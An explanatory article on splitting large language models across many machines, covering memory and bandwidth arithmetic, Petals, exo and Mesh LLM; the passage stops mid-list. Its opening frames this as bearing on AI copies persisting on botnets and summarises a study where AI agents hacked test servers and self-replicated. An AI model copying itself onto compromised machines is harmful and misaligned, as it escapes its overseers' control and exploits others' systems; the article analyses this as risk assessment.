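# Running and training large AI models across many weak, scattered devices

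## Why large models are hard to run on scattered machines

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A "70B" model has 70 billion of them. Companies normally train and run such models in data centres, on graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once) connected by very fast links. Since 2022, several projects have instead trained or run large models on machines that belong to many different people and are connected over the ordinary internet.

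Those projects bear on the AI safety question of whether copies of a large model that nobody controls could persist on a botnet, a set of compromised devices under one remote controller. Criminals can assemble botnets from ordinary machines because malicious software runs on almost any device. Researchers disagree about how hard such copies of a model would be to remove, but the copies would first have to be able to run. A large model needs far more memory than ordinary malware and, once it spans several machines, fast links between them.

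In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents copy an openly available model from one deliberately vulnerable test server to the next. Each copy meant moving about 119 gigabytes (GB), and the receiving server needed GPUs with enough memory to run the model. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs today, though Air and colleagues add that capable models are shrinking and GPUs are becoming more common. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, contrasted copying such a model with copying a small worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects the size of current models to make covert spread easy to detect, but says better hardware and algorithms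 may change this.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It consists of a stack of layers, each with its own share of the weights. To produce one token, the computer makes a forward pass. It turns the latest token into a row of numbers, sends that row through every layer in order, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one and starts again. Each pass needs the token from the previous pass, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, so extra hardware cannot run the 500 passes for a 500-token reply in parallel. The computer also keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the KV cache, which takes up memory alongside the weights and grows with the length of the text.

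Generating each token requires the weights of every layer, and an ordinary computer spends its time fetching them from memory. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a desktop or server processor performs about a trillion operations per second but reads only about 50 GB per second from main memory. It would have to do about 20 operations on each byte to stay busy, but generating a single token with 4-bit weights takes only four operations per byte.

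Dividing memory bandwidth by model size gives the maximum number of tokens per second. An 8B model at 4 bits per weight occupies 4 GB, so the processor can read all of it about 12 times a second and write at most 12 tokens in that time. A 70B model occupies 35 GB, so even a computer with that much free memory can write at most 1.4 tokens, or roughly one word, per second.

### How a model learns

Hugging Face's guide *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts tokens in a batch of text. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have reduced the error. The optimizer, the rule for updating weights, then adjusts each weight slightly.

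When several machines train one model on different text, they also have to merge what they learned. They usually average their gradients at every step before updating their weights, so they all keep identical weights. A step in a recent large run covers roughly 4 to 60 million tokens, and a run covers trillions. Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens at about 4 million per step, which required about 350,000 merges.

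### The memory arithmetic

For inference (running a finished model), the size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which shrinks the model but loses some precision. The model that Air and colleagues used has 122 billion parameters and takes up 119 GB, or just under 8 bits per parameter.

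Training takes much more memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) lists the usual 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimizer and its common variant AdamW keep. The figure goes back at least to *ZeRO* (2019), where it helped explain why a GPU with 32 GB of memory could not train GPT-2. The model's 1.5 billion weights fill only 3 GB, but training them at 16 bytes each takes 24 GB, before any working space.

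| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Ordinary training | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the training data structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16,000 GB | 200 |

These figures are minimums, because inference also needs memory for the KV cache, and training needs it for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Hugging Face finds that with long texts or large batches, activations take up more memory than anything else.

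A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold the 8B model at 4 bits with room left over, but it cannot hold the 70B model. The trillion-parameter model would need at least 32 such laptops just to store its 4-bit weights, even if they ran nothing else, and ordinary training would need a thousand. Models much larger than 8B must be split across several of these machines, so the links between them matter.

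### What a data centre takes for granted

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research on training over the internet, lists three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable set of machines run by one operator.

Inside a server, GPUs exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Between servers, the rate falls to tens of gigabytes per second, and messages arrive within a few microseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), or 0.0075 GB per second, which is thousands of times slower than the link between two servers. At that speed, uploading the 119 GB model above would take nearly four and a half hours. Typical speeds may be even lower. SpeedOf.Me's *State of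 Internet Speed H1 2026* (2026) reports an upload speed of 39 Mbit/s for desktop connections, with a delay of 35 milliseconds. That delay is also thousands of times longer than the delay between servers, and a better subscription improves it less than it improves bandwidth, because part of the delay comes from distance.

Identical chips matter because no machine can begin the next training step until all of them have finished the current one. If the work is divided equally, the group runs only as fast as its slowest machine, and a machine too small for its share cannot take part.

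Lockstep also means that one dead machine stops the whole job, and the chance of a failure grows with the number of machines. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) gives a rule of thumb: if a node fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes will see around 44 failures a day. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs did better, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could tolerate these interruptions because it owned the machines. Software restarted the job from a saved copy, on spare hardware if necessary.

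The same remedy fails with home computers. If 1,000 of them train together and each drops out once a day, the job stops every 86 seconds on average. On the Aurora supercomputer, Foreman measured about a minute just to reload the 232 GB saved state of a 20B model. A home machine that had to fetch that state from a peer with a 60 Mbit/s upload would wait more than eight hours.

### Four ways to divide the work

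Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layers. Each node (one participant's machine, or a group of machines acting as one) holds a stage of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next node. Data parallelism gives every node a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text, and the nodes then merge their updates to the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so each machine holds a slice of every large table of weights and computes part of every multiplication. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. It places different experts on different machines.

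Tensor parallelism is the least suited to slow links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the machines have to combine partial results after every one or two multiplications, which comes to about two exchanges per layer in a forward pass. A model with 120 layers would need 240 exchanges for every token. These would add about 2 milliseconds at 9 microseconds each, a delay Epoch AI uses for data-centre hardware, but more than 8 seconds at 35 milliseconds each. Even inside a data centre, when Hugging Face spread a training job across two servers instead of one, throughput fell by around 43% with tensor parallelism and by 14% with pipeline parallelism.

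Expert parallelism has a similar weakness, since tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek-V3, a 671B model of this type, limits each token to at most four nodes for that reason. Splitting by experts also doesn't reduce the total memory needed. Each token uses only a few experts, but the next may need others, so the devices together have to keep all of them in memory.

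Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. In the 8.6B model that Avraham and colleagues trained, a standard layer would pass on 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits each, they take up about 20 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbit/s link carries in under 3 milliseconds. For inference, network delay therefore matters more than message size. Ten stages in ten homes, at 35 milliseconds per hand-off, would add about a third of a second to every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) concludes that inside data centres, too, delay between chips now matters more to inference than bandwidth does.

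For training, the hand-offs are much larger, because whole passages go through at once. A passage of 4,096 tokens in the same model makes 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, or 11 seconds of upload from a home. Training pipelines also leave nodes idle while they wait for work to reach them. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting each batch into pieces, or micro-batches. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle time as a fraction of the useful time is

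(*p* − 1) / *m*

so 8 stages and 32 micro-batches waste time equal to about 22% of the useful work. A single user's chat has no such pieces to fill the gaps. While one node works on the next token, all the others wait, unless they have other people's requests to serve.

Data parallelism communicates only once per training step, but it sends a gradient for every weight. For a 70B model on eight devices, Mehta calculates that each device sends 245 GB per step. This would take about nine hours at 60 Mbit/s, whereas in a data centre the exchange has to finish within seconds. Every node must also hold the full training state, unless the pool also splits the model another way. Avraham and colleagues kept only pipeline and data parallelism for use over the internet, and had to alter both so that the nodes sent less.

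### The 5,000-year estimate

Epoch AI worked out how long unaltered data parallelism would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million, which makes some 235,000 updates. At each update a node has to send and receive a gradient for all 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits each:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8 days

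Over 235,000 updates, this comes to about 5,000 years. At the 39 Mbit/s that SpeedOf.Me measured, it would be closer to 8,000 years. By the same calculation, the largest model that home nodes could merge in ten minutes has only about 600 million parameters.

The estimate counts only communication time and assumes that every home can hold the full training state, which is nearly 11,000 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Adding participants would not shorten each merge, because every node would still have to send a full-sized gradient. A larger group could process larger batches and so need fewer merges, but Foreman notes that past a certain batch size the speedup levels off and training becomes unstable.

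The 5,000-year figure is a product of three numbers (parameters, bits per parameter and merges), and reducing any of them shortens the time in proportion, so it doesn't rule out training over the internet. Sending gradients at 16 bits halves the time, and methods that merge once in several hundred steps divide it by several hundred. Epoch AI itself concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit such training any time soon. It was less confident that small owners could pool enough computing power to match the largest companies this decade.

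### Linked data centres and crowds of small owners

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate names for two kinds of training across many locations. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. The main attraction is electricity, because a company that cannot get 10 gigawatts at one site may be able to get one gigawatt at each of ten. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates the run. Kryś and colleagues class INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained over the internet in 2024, as decentralised, though they note that no training protocol had yet become fully so.

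Companies with several data centres and crowds of small owners use the same methods for sending less data, so progress by one group tends to help the other, but their hardware has little in common. A company with ten sites can lease unused optical fibre between them, and all three of the data centre's assumptions still hold within each site. For a crowd of small owners, all three may fail. Some projects fall in between, with strangers who each contribute a server full of data-centre GPUs. A "node" in a published result can therefore be a laptop or a machine that costs as much as a house, and a run that needed the expensive kind is weak evidence about what a botnet of home computers could do.

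## Petals: one model split across volunteers' graphics cards

Petals is free software that runs a large language model on graphics cards belonging to different people. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues presented it in *Petals* (2022) as a way to use models such as BLOOM-176B, which anyone could download but few could run. BLOOM's weights take up 352 GB at 16 bits per weight, while most gaming cards hold 8 to 24 GB. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) describes the system as running on "the idle resources of volunteers" and growing out of BigScience, the research collaboration that released BLOOM.

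Petals uses pipeline parallelism for inference, with one stage on each volunteer's machine.

### The path of one token

A server is a machine that holds layers of the model, and a client is a machine that someone uses to generate text. One machine can be both. A server needs a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory, but a client doesn't need a graphics card. For BLOOM, a client needs about 12 GB of ordinary memory, mostly for the embedding table, which holds 14,336 numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary.

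BLOOM has 70 layers. Producing one token takes four steps:

1. The client looks up the row for the latest token and sends it to the first server.
2. That server runs the row through its layers and passes the result on to the server with the next layers.
3. The other servers do the same until the row has gone through all 70 layers.
4. The client receives the final row, uses it to pick the next token and starts again.

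Each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers until the reply is finished, so only the newest token's row has to travel. In the simplest version of Petals, every result goes back to the client, which forwards it to the next server. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) recommend that each server send its result to the client and the next server at the same time. The row then reaches the next server sooner, and the client still gets the copy it needs if a server fails.

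The length of the chain depends on how much memory each server has. With 8 GB cards, BLOOM at 16 bits needs at least 44 servers. Petals stores nearly all the weights at 8 bits, which cuts the minimum to 22 and halves the number of hand-offs. BLOOM's average score on three language benchmarks barely changed, from 70.1% at 16 bits to 70.3% at 8 bits.

### Finding servers and filling gaps

Servers use a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' own machines, to announce which layers they hold and how many tokens per second they can process. No central computer assigns the layers. The client reads this directory and pings the candidate servers to measure the delay to each one. It adds the time each server would need to process its layers, then searches for the fastest chain of servers that covers the whole model. When a server disappears, the client repairs the chain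 without recomputing all of it.

The pool can produce text only if every layer is on at least one server, and its total capacity is that of the layer with the least capacity. If the servers with layers 1 to 40 can together process 300 tokens per second, but those with layers 41 to 70 can process only 50, the whole pool can process only 50. A new server therefore takes consecutive layers where capacity is lowest.

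Servers already in the pool periodically check whether they should switch to different layers. A server first simulates how the others would respond, and it switches only if total throughput would rise by at least 20%. With a lower threshold, servers switched too often. Each switch wipes the KV caches for the layers involved, which slows any replies in progress.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this scheme on 206 simulated servers of uneven speed and size. The number online rose and fell in a daily pattern, from lows of about 15–25 to peaks of 100–110. When servers picked their layers at random, they usually left some layers uncovered, and the pool produced nothing. When only new servers chose their layers carefully, throughput collapsed as others left. With full rebalancing, the pool stayed connected throughout and was mostly within 10–15% of the best possible throughput. The simulation used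 no GPUs, so it supports the method of assigning layers but doesn't show how fast a real pool would run.

### When a server fails in the middle of a reply

When a server goes offline, its KV cache is lost. The client could restart the reply, but a long reply on many unreliable machines might then never finish. The client could also skip caching and send the whole text through the model for every new token, but this gets slower as the text grows.

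Petals avoids both by having the client save everything it sends to each stage. If a server fails, the client finds another server, or several, with the same layers and sends them the saved inputs. The replacements use these inputs to rebuild the lost KV cache, and the reply continues from where it stopped. The other stages keep their caches and don't repeat any work.

Borzunov and colleagues compared the three methods on a 7.1B version of BLOOM, split into four stages. They made each transmission between stages fail with a fixed probability and measured the speed in tokens per second over 1,024 tokens:

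| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the reply after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | Unfinished after an hour |
| Keep no caches | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A text of 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 transmissions over four stages. If one in 1,000 transmissions fails, the chance that none fail is under 2%, which is why restarting does so badly. When nothing fails, Petals is slower than plain caching, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to less mature code.

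All four cards were in one computer with no limit on bandwidth, so the test leaves out most of the time needed to resend the saved inputs over the internet. For a model that passes on 8,192 numbers per token, 1,000 tokens of saved input come to about 16 MB at 16 bits per number, which takes 1.3 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. The delay is much longer if no other server has the missing layers, because a server then needs a few minutes to load them. The client has no backup, so if it goes offline, the reply ends.

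### The speed of a single reply

Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, give a formula for the time per token. After the first token, which takes longer because the servers have to process the whole prompt, each token takes

*T* = Σ (*d* + *k* × *c*)

The sum covers all the servers in the chain. For each server, *d* is the network delay, *k* is the number of layers it runs and *c* is its computing time per layer. If every result goes back through the client, *d* is the round trip between client and server. If the servers pass results on directly, *d* is the one-way delay to each server, and the final trip back to the client is added to the sum. Sun and colleagues checked the formula against Petals running BLOOM. Computing time rose linearly with the number of layers, and other people's requests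 barely affected it as long as all the requests fitted in the card's memory.

The network delay has two parts: the time a message needs to cover the distance and the time the sender needs to put all its bits on the line. The second part is tiny here. Llama 2 70B passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at 16 bits each:

8,192 × 16 bits ÷ 100 Mbit/s ≈ 1.3 milliseconds

Petals also compresses these messages to 8 bits per number, which halves the time needed to transmit them. A message can still take 50 milliseconds or more to travel between distant places, and more bandwidth doesn't shorten that delay.

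Borzunov and colleagues confirmed this by running both models under simulated network conditions. The "virtual servers" in the table are slices of A100 data-centre cards that stand in for weaker machines. Speeds are in tokens per second for each user, over 128 tokens, and delays are round trips.

| Model and servers | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
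| Llama 2 70B, 3 T4 cards | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM-176B, 3 A100 cards | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM-176B, 12 virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| BLOOM-176B, 10 RTX 3090 cards, 10 users at once | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

Cutting bandwidth to a tenth had little effect on speed. Adding delay slowed every setup, especially the long chains. With longer texts of 2,048 tokens, speeds were usually about a tenth lower.

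The Llama 2 result fits the formula almost exactly. A token took 0.44 seconds on the fast network and 0.64 seconds with the added delay, a difference of 0.2 seconds. A token that passes directly through three servers and back to the client makes four one-way trips, which at 50 milliseconds each also add up to 0.2 seconds.

The formula is less accurate for longer chains. With 12 servers, the delay added about 0.95 seconds per token, while the formula predicted 0.65 seconds for direct hand-offs and 1.2 seconds for round trips through the client. With ten cards and ten simultaneous users, the delay added about 2 seconds, twice the higher prediction. The formula describes a single undisturbed request, so it overestimates the speed of a busy pool.

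A larger pool therefore does not by itself make a reply faster. Extra servers help a single user only if they allow a better chain, with servers that are closer, faster or able to hold more layers each.

The most realistic test used 14 servers in Europe and North America that belonged to private individuals and university labs. Their cards ranged from the RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming model, to the A5000, made for workstations. Their connections ran at 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s, and four of the servers were behind firewalls. Together they ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second, which means a 500-token reply takes ten minutes. The speed was 0.79 tokens per second for texts of 2,048 tokens. Borzunov and colleagues describe about one token per second as enough for many interactive uses.

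This is good evidence that strangers' machines on two continents can jointly run a model too large for any one of them. But it overstates how well ordinary home computers would do, because every server had a dedicated graphics card and most homes upload at less than 100 Mbit/s. The lack of graphics cards would matter a great deal even for a single reply, while the lower bandwidth would matter little.

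### Offloading: the alternative on one machine

A person with one small graphics card can also run a large model alone, by offloading. The weights stay in the computer's main memory or on its solid-state drive, and the computer copies each layer to the card just before using it. Offloading doesn't require a network or volunteers, but the computer has to copy the entire model to the card for every token.

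For BLOOM at 8 bits, Borzunov and colleagues calculated the shortest possible time over a fast connection between memory and card:

176 GB × 8 ÷ 256 Gbit/s = 5.5 seconds per token

With the weights on a solid-state drive, the calculated minimum is 22 seconds per token. Real offloading software was slower than calculated. In the 2023 tests, BLOOM took about 20 seconds per token even with its weights in main memory, and Llama 2 70B took about 7 seconds.

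Petals was therefore 11 times as fast as offloading for Llama 2, even with 100 milliseconds of delay. For BLOOM, the 14 servers on two continents were about 17 times as fast as offloading's measured speed, but less than 5 times as fast as its theoretical best. The project's slogan of "up to 10x faster" is fair as a comparison with the offloading software that people had.

A single machine can also avoid offloading by running the model on an ordinary processor, straight from main memory. A 70B model at 4 bits runs this way at up to 1.4 tokens per second, nearly as fast as on the three T4 cards with a 100-millisecond delay. BLOOM at 8 bits would need 176 GB of free memory, which few desktops have, and would reach at most 0.28 tokens per second. Splitting a model over the internet makes most sense when the model is too big for any machine its users have.

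Offloading does much better when the computer handles many texts at once, because it can use each layer for all of them before fetching the next. With 64 passages of 128 tokens, the theoretical best for offloading BLOOM was 170 tokens per second, and the 14 servers reached 179. Both speeds are for processing existing text, which the model can do in parallel, not for generating new text.

Bandwidth also matters for such batches, since thousands of rows cross each link together. On the 12 virtual servers, throughput fell from 180 tokens per second at 1 Gbit/s to 66 at 100 Mbit/s. With 100 milliseconds of delay as well, it fell to 44.

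Users need batches for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular task. Petals supports only a light form of fine-tuning, in which the client trains a small set of extra weights stored on its own machine and the servers' weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning all of BLOOM in the ordinary way would take almost 3,000 GB of GPU memory.

### Many users at once

While one server works on a token, the rest of the chain is free for other people's requests. On ten RTX 3090 cards with a fast network, a single user got 1.65 tokens per second. Three simultaneous users each got the same speed, and ten got 1.17 each, which raised the cards' combined output about sevenfold to 11.7 tokens per second. Sharing still helped on 12 virtual servers with 100-millisecond round trips, where eight simultaneous users each lost only about 20% of their speed.

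Memory limits the number of users because every reply in progress needs its own KV cache. Sun and colleagues calculated this limit for an A100 card with 53 of BLOOM's layers and a 100 Mbit/s connection. That setup could process over 700 tokens per second and send over 400, enough for more than 80 simultaneous replies. But the memory left after loading the layers could hold the caches for only 21 short replies of 128 tokens each.

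Sun and colleagues also found that Petals managed this memory badly. It set aside a fixed amount for caches, regardless of how many requests were likely to arrive, and filled the rest with layers. Servers then ran out of cache space, and new requests had to wait. They instead loaded 41 layers on each A100, down from 53, and used their own algorithm to decide where to place the layers and how to route requests.

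In a test on nine servers of unequal size, with simulated delays between distant groups, the average time per token fell from 4.6–6.3 seconds to 1–2 seconds, mostly because the wait for the first token was shorter. Across all the tests, the improvement was 60–80%. *Parallax* (2025), which presents a later system for the same purpose, describes a related weakness in Petals, which has no global scheduler, so each client picks its route without coordinating with the others.

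Some of the slowness of Petals was therefore due to its software, and better planning could remove it. The trips between servers would remain.

### Dishonest servers and private text

Petals relies on most volunteers to run their servers correctly and honestly. A faulty or malicious server can return wrong numbers, and the client can't quickly detect them because properly checking a result means repeating the computation.

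Borzunov and colleagues suggest adding validators, machines that send test requests to every server and ban those that answer wrongly. The tests would have to look like ordinary requests, or a dishonest server could recognize them and answer only those correctly. Clients could also run the same text through several separate chains and compare the results, though this means doing all the work more than once. The 2022 paper proposes a financial deterrent, in which servers deposit points and lose them if somebody proves an answer wrong. All three are proposals for future work, and the first two would reduce the risk of a wrong answer but not eliminate it.

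Privacy is harder to protect, because a server with the first layers can work out the client's text from the rows it receives. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private pool. Cryptographic methods or special hardware might solve the problem later, but Petals includes neither.

The system also gave people little reason to contribute, because anyone could use the pool without running a server. Both papers suggest reward points that volunteers could spend on faster service. According to the project's own description, volunteers who hosted at least ten layers could have their names listed, as public thanks, on the page that monitored the pool.

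### What became of the public pool

The public pool later ran newer models at higher speeds. The project's description, as copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B. The release notes, also copied there, list about 2 tokens per second for Falcon 180B in the project's chat application. The description also includes Llama 3.1 405B, without a speed.

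These are the developers' best figures, given without details of the servers or connections. By the formula, a speed of 6 tokens per second leaves 167 milliseconds for all the computing and trips each token needs. Three one-way trips of 50 milliseconds would use nearly all of that, so the peak speed must have come from a short chain of fast cards fairly close together. A user whose chain crossed an ocean several times would have got a much lower speed.

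Development has since stopped. In May 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as 7 September 2024, the latest release as September 2023, and no active maintainers. The developers have not formally closed the project, and researchers still use the code. Sun and colleagues, who in 2025 called Petals the leading system of its kind, ran a modified version on their own GPUs.

It is unclear how many volunteers still run public servers, since these records cover only the software. A server count alone wouldn't show whether the public pool works, because even a large pool can't generate any tokens unless every layer is on at least one server.

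## exo and Mesh LLM: pooling the computers a group already owns

exo and Mesh LLM are mainly for people or teams who already own several computers and want to run a model too large for any one of them. Petals, by contrast, was built to pool strangers' machines, which are often far apart. exo is free software from the company EXO Labs, made for computers on one local network, usually in one room. Mesh LLM can also connect machines over the internet.

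Computers running exo find each other automatically. EXO Labs says the software then divides a model among them based on each machine's resources and the speed of the links between them. When exo splits a model by layers, a machine with 512 GB of memory can take about twice as many layers as one with 256 GB. Other programs send their requests to a single address, as if the whole model ran on one computer.

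EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* describes an early demonstration on eight small desktop Macs with 64 GB of memory each. The cluster generated 5.37 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 but only 0.88 with the smaller Llama 3.1 405B, both at 4 bits per weight. DeepSeek-V3 was faster because, as a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

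### Reading the prompt on one machine and writing the answer on another

Answering a request has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the computer reads the whole prompt at once and builds the KV cache. Each weight it fetches from memory serves thousands of tokens, so the time depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth sets the speed.

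In EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, the company gave each phase to the machine better suited to it. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, calculates about four times as fast as the Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop. The Mac Studio has three times the memory bandwidth. EXO Labs tested them on Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight:

| | DGX Spark | Mac Studio (M3 Ultra chip) | Both together |
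|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, trillion FLOP/s | about 100 | about 26 | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 819 GB/s | – |
| Reading 8,192 tokens | 1.47 s | 5.57 s | 1.47 s |
| Writing 32 tokens | 2.87 s | 0.85 s | 0.85 s |
| Total | 4.34 s | 6.42 s | 2.32 s |

The reading times are close to what the hardware figures predict. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so this prompt needs about 131 trillion operations, which should take 1.3 seconds on the Spark and 5 seconds on the Mac. To write each token, the machine has to fetch 16 GB of weights, which takes at least 59 milliseconds on the Spark and 20 on the Mac.

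The Spark sends the KV cache to the Mac layer by layer over a 10 Gbit/s cable while it is still processing the rest of the prompt. The total time equals the sum of the two phases, so the transfer added no visible delay.

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The "4x" in the title is close to the 3.8-fold gain in reading speed. The test also favoured the pair because the output was only 32 tokens, or about 24 words. At the same speeds, a 1,000-token answer would take about 28 seconds on the pair and 32 on the Mac alone, a gain of only 15%. The arrangement is most useful for short answers to long prompts, such as a question about a long document.

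An independent test supports half of this division of labour, using the Mac to generate answers. In *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, Kampman (2026) found that a Mac Studio with the less powerful M4 Max chip generated answers faster than the DGX Spark's GB10 chip.

The pairing seems to have remained a demonstration. The Spark runs Linux, and according to EXO Labs' later documentation, exo can't use the GPU on Linux and runs only on the CPU. There is also less reason to pair newer Macs with a Spark. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that Macs with the M5 Ultra chip start answering up to 4.6 times as fast as those with the M3 Ultra, a larger gain than the Spark provided.

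### Trillion-parameter models on four Macs

A gaming card's memory is separate from the computer's main memory. In a Mac, the processor and GPU share one pool, called unified memory. A Mac Studio can have up to 512 GB of it, so a few Macs can hold models that would fill dozens of gaming cards.

exo's documentation still uses results from December 2025 as its benchmarks. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four M3 Ultra Mac Studios on loan from Apple. They had 1.5 terabytes of memory between them and cost just under $40,000. Thunderbolt 5 cables connected each Mac directly to all the others. The Macs used remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer reach another's memory while bypassing most of the operating system. This cut the delay between machines from 300 microseconds to under 50.

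Geerling compared exo, which used tensor parallelism, with llama.cpp, another free program for running models, which split them by layers and did not support RDMA. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* lists the speeds, in tokens per second:

| Model | Software | 1 Mac | 2 Macs | 4 Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
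| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | exo | Does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | llama.cpp | Does not fit | 18.5 | – |

The single-Mac speed for DeepSeek may not be comparable with the others. EXO Labs labels the four-Mac run as 8-bit, and at 8 bits the model's 671 GB of weights would not fit on one Mac.

Adding Macs provides more memory, whichever way the model is split. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up more than 600 GB, so it can't run from the memory of one Mac but runs well on two. Adding Macs can also increase speed, but only tensor parallelism speeds up a single reply. An Apple researcher says in *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* that pipeline parallelism "does not speed up the inference", since only one Mac at a time can work on a token. Qwen3 fits on one Mac, so splitting it by layers only added overhead,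 and llama.cpp lost a quarter of its speed on four Macs. With tensor parallelism, all four Macs work on the same layer at once, and exo ran 1.6 times as fast as on one.

This is well short of the 3.2-times speedup that EXO Labs advertises as the maximum for four devices. Apple came closer, reaching nearly three times the speed on four M3 Ultra Macs with a 27B model that uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models like those in the table require less computation between exchanges, so the exchanges probably take up a larger share of the time.

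Tensor parallelism depends on the very short delays between these Macs. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, tested exo on a similar set of Macs that Apple also supplied. Weinbach reports that Kimi K2 ran at about 25 tokens per second with RDMA and 5 with an ordinary connection over the same kind of cable, a difference of 160 milliseconds per token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and tensor parallelism needs about two exchanges per layer. If both runs used tensor parallelism, an extra 1.3 milliseconds per exchange was enough to cut the speed by four-fifths.

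The newest figures for this kind of cluster come from Apple's MLX software, which exo also uses to run models. In October 2026, Apple ran Muse Spark Open, an 816B mixture-of-experts model, on four M5 Ultra Macs at over 36 tokens per second. The model takes up about 493 GB at 4 bits per weight, so one 512 GB Mac doesn't have quite enough memory for both the model and its intermediate results. Apple also says four of the new Macs run inference three times as fast as one, according to MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026).

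These clusters are small and need careful setup. Geerling had repeated trouble with the prerelease software and sometimes had to restart the whole cluster. No switch exists for Thunderbolt 5, so every pair of Macs needs its own cable, and Geerling had seen no RDMA cluster with more than four Macs. According to EXO Labs, all of them must also run exactly the same version of macOS. UMFT's *Project Report* (2026) does describe a stable cluster of four Mac Studios at a Romanian medical university. Setup may also become easier, as AppleInsider's *Apple's 'Harbor' app will make running local AI across multiple Macs trivial* (2026) reports that Apple is developing an app to turn several Macs into one private AI server.

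Weinbach says that paying a company per token is cheaper than buying such a cluster, and sees more sense in pooling Macs that a team already uses for other work. Clark argues in *Import AI 432* that home-built clusters could make people less dependent on the few companies that run the largest models.

### Mesh LLM and Buzz

Mesh LLM decides for each request whether the model needs splitting at all. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes three ways to handle a request:

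- The user's own machine runs the model.
- Another machine that already has the model loaded runs it and sends back the answer.
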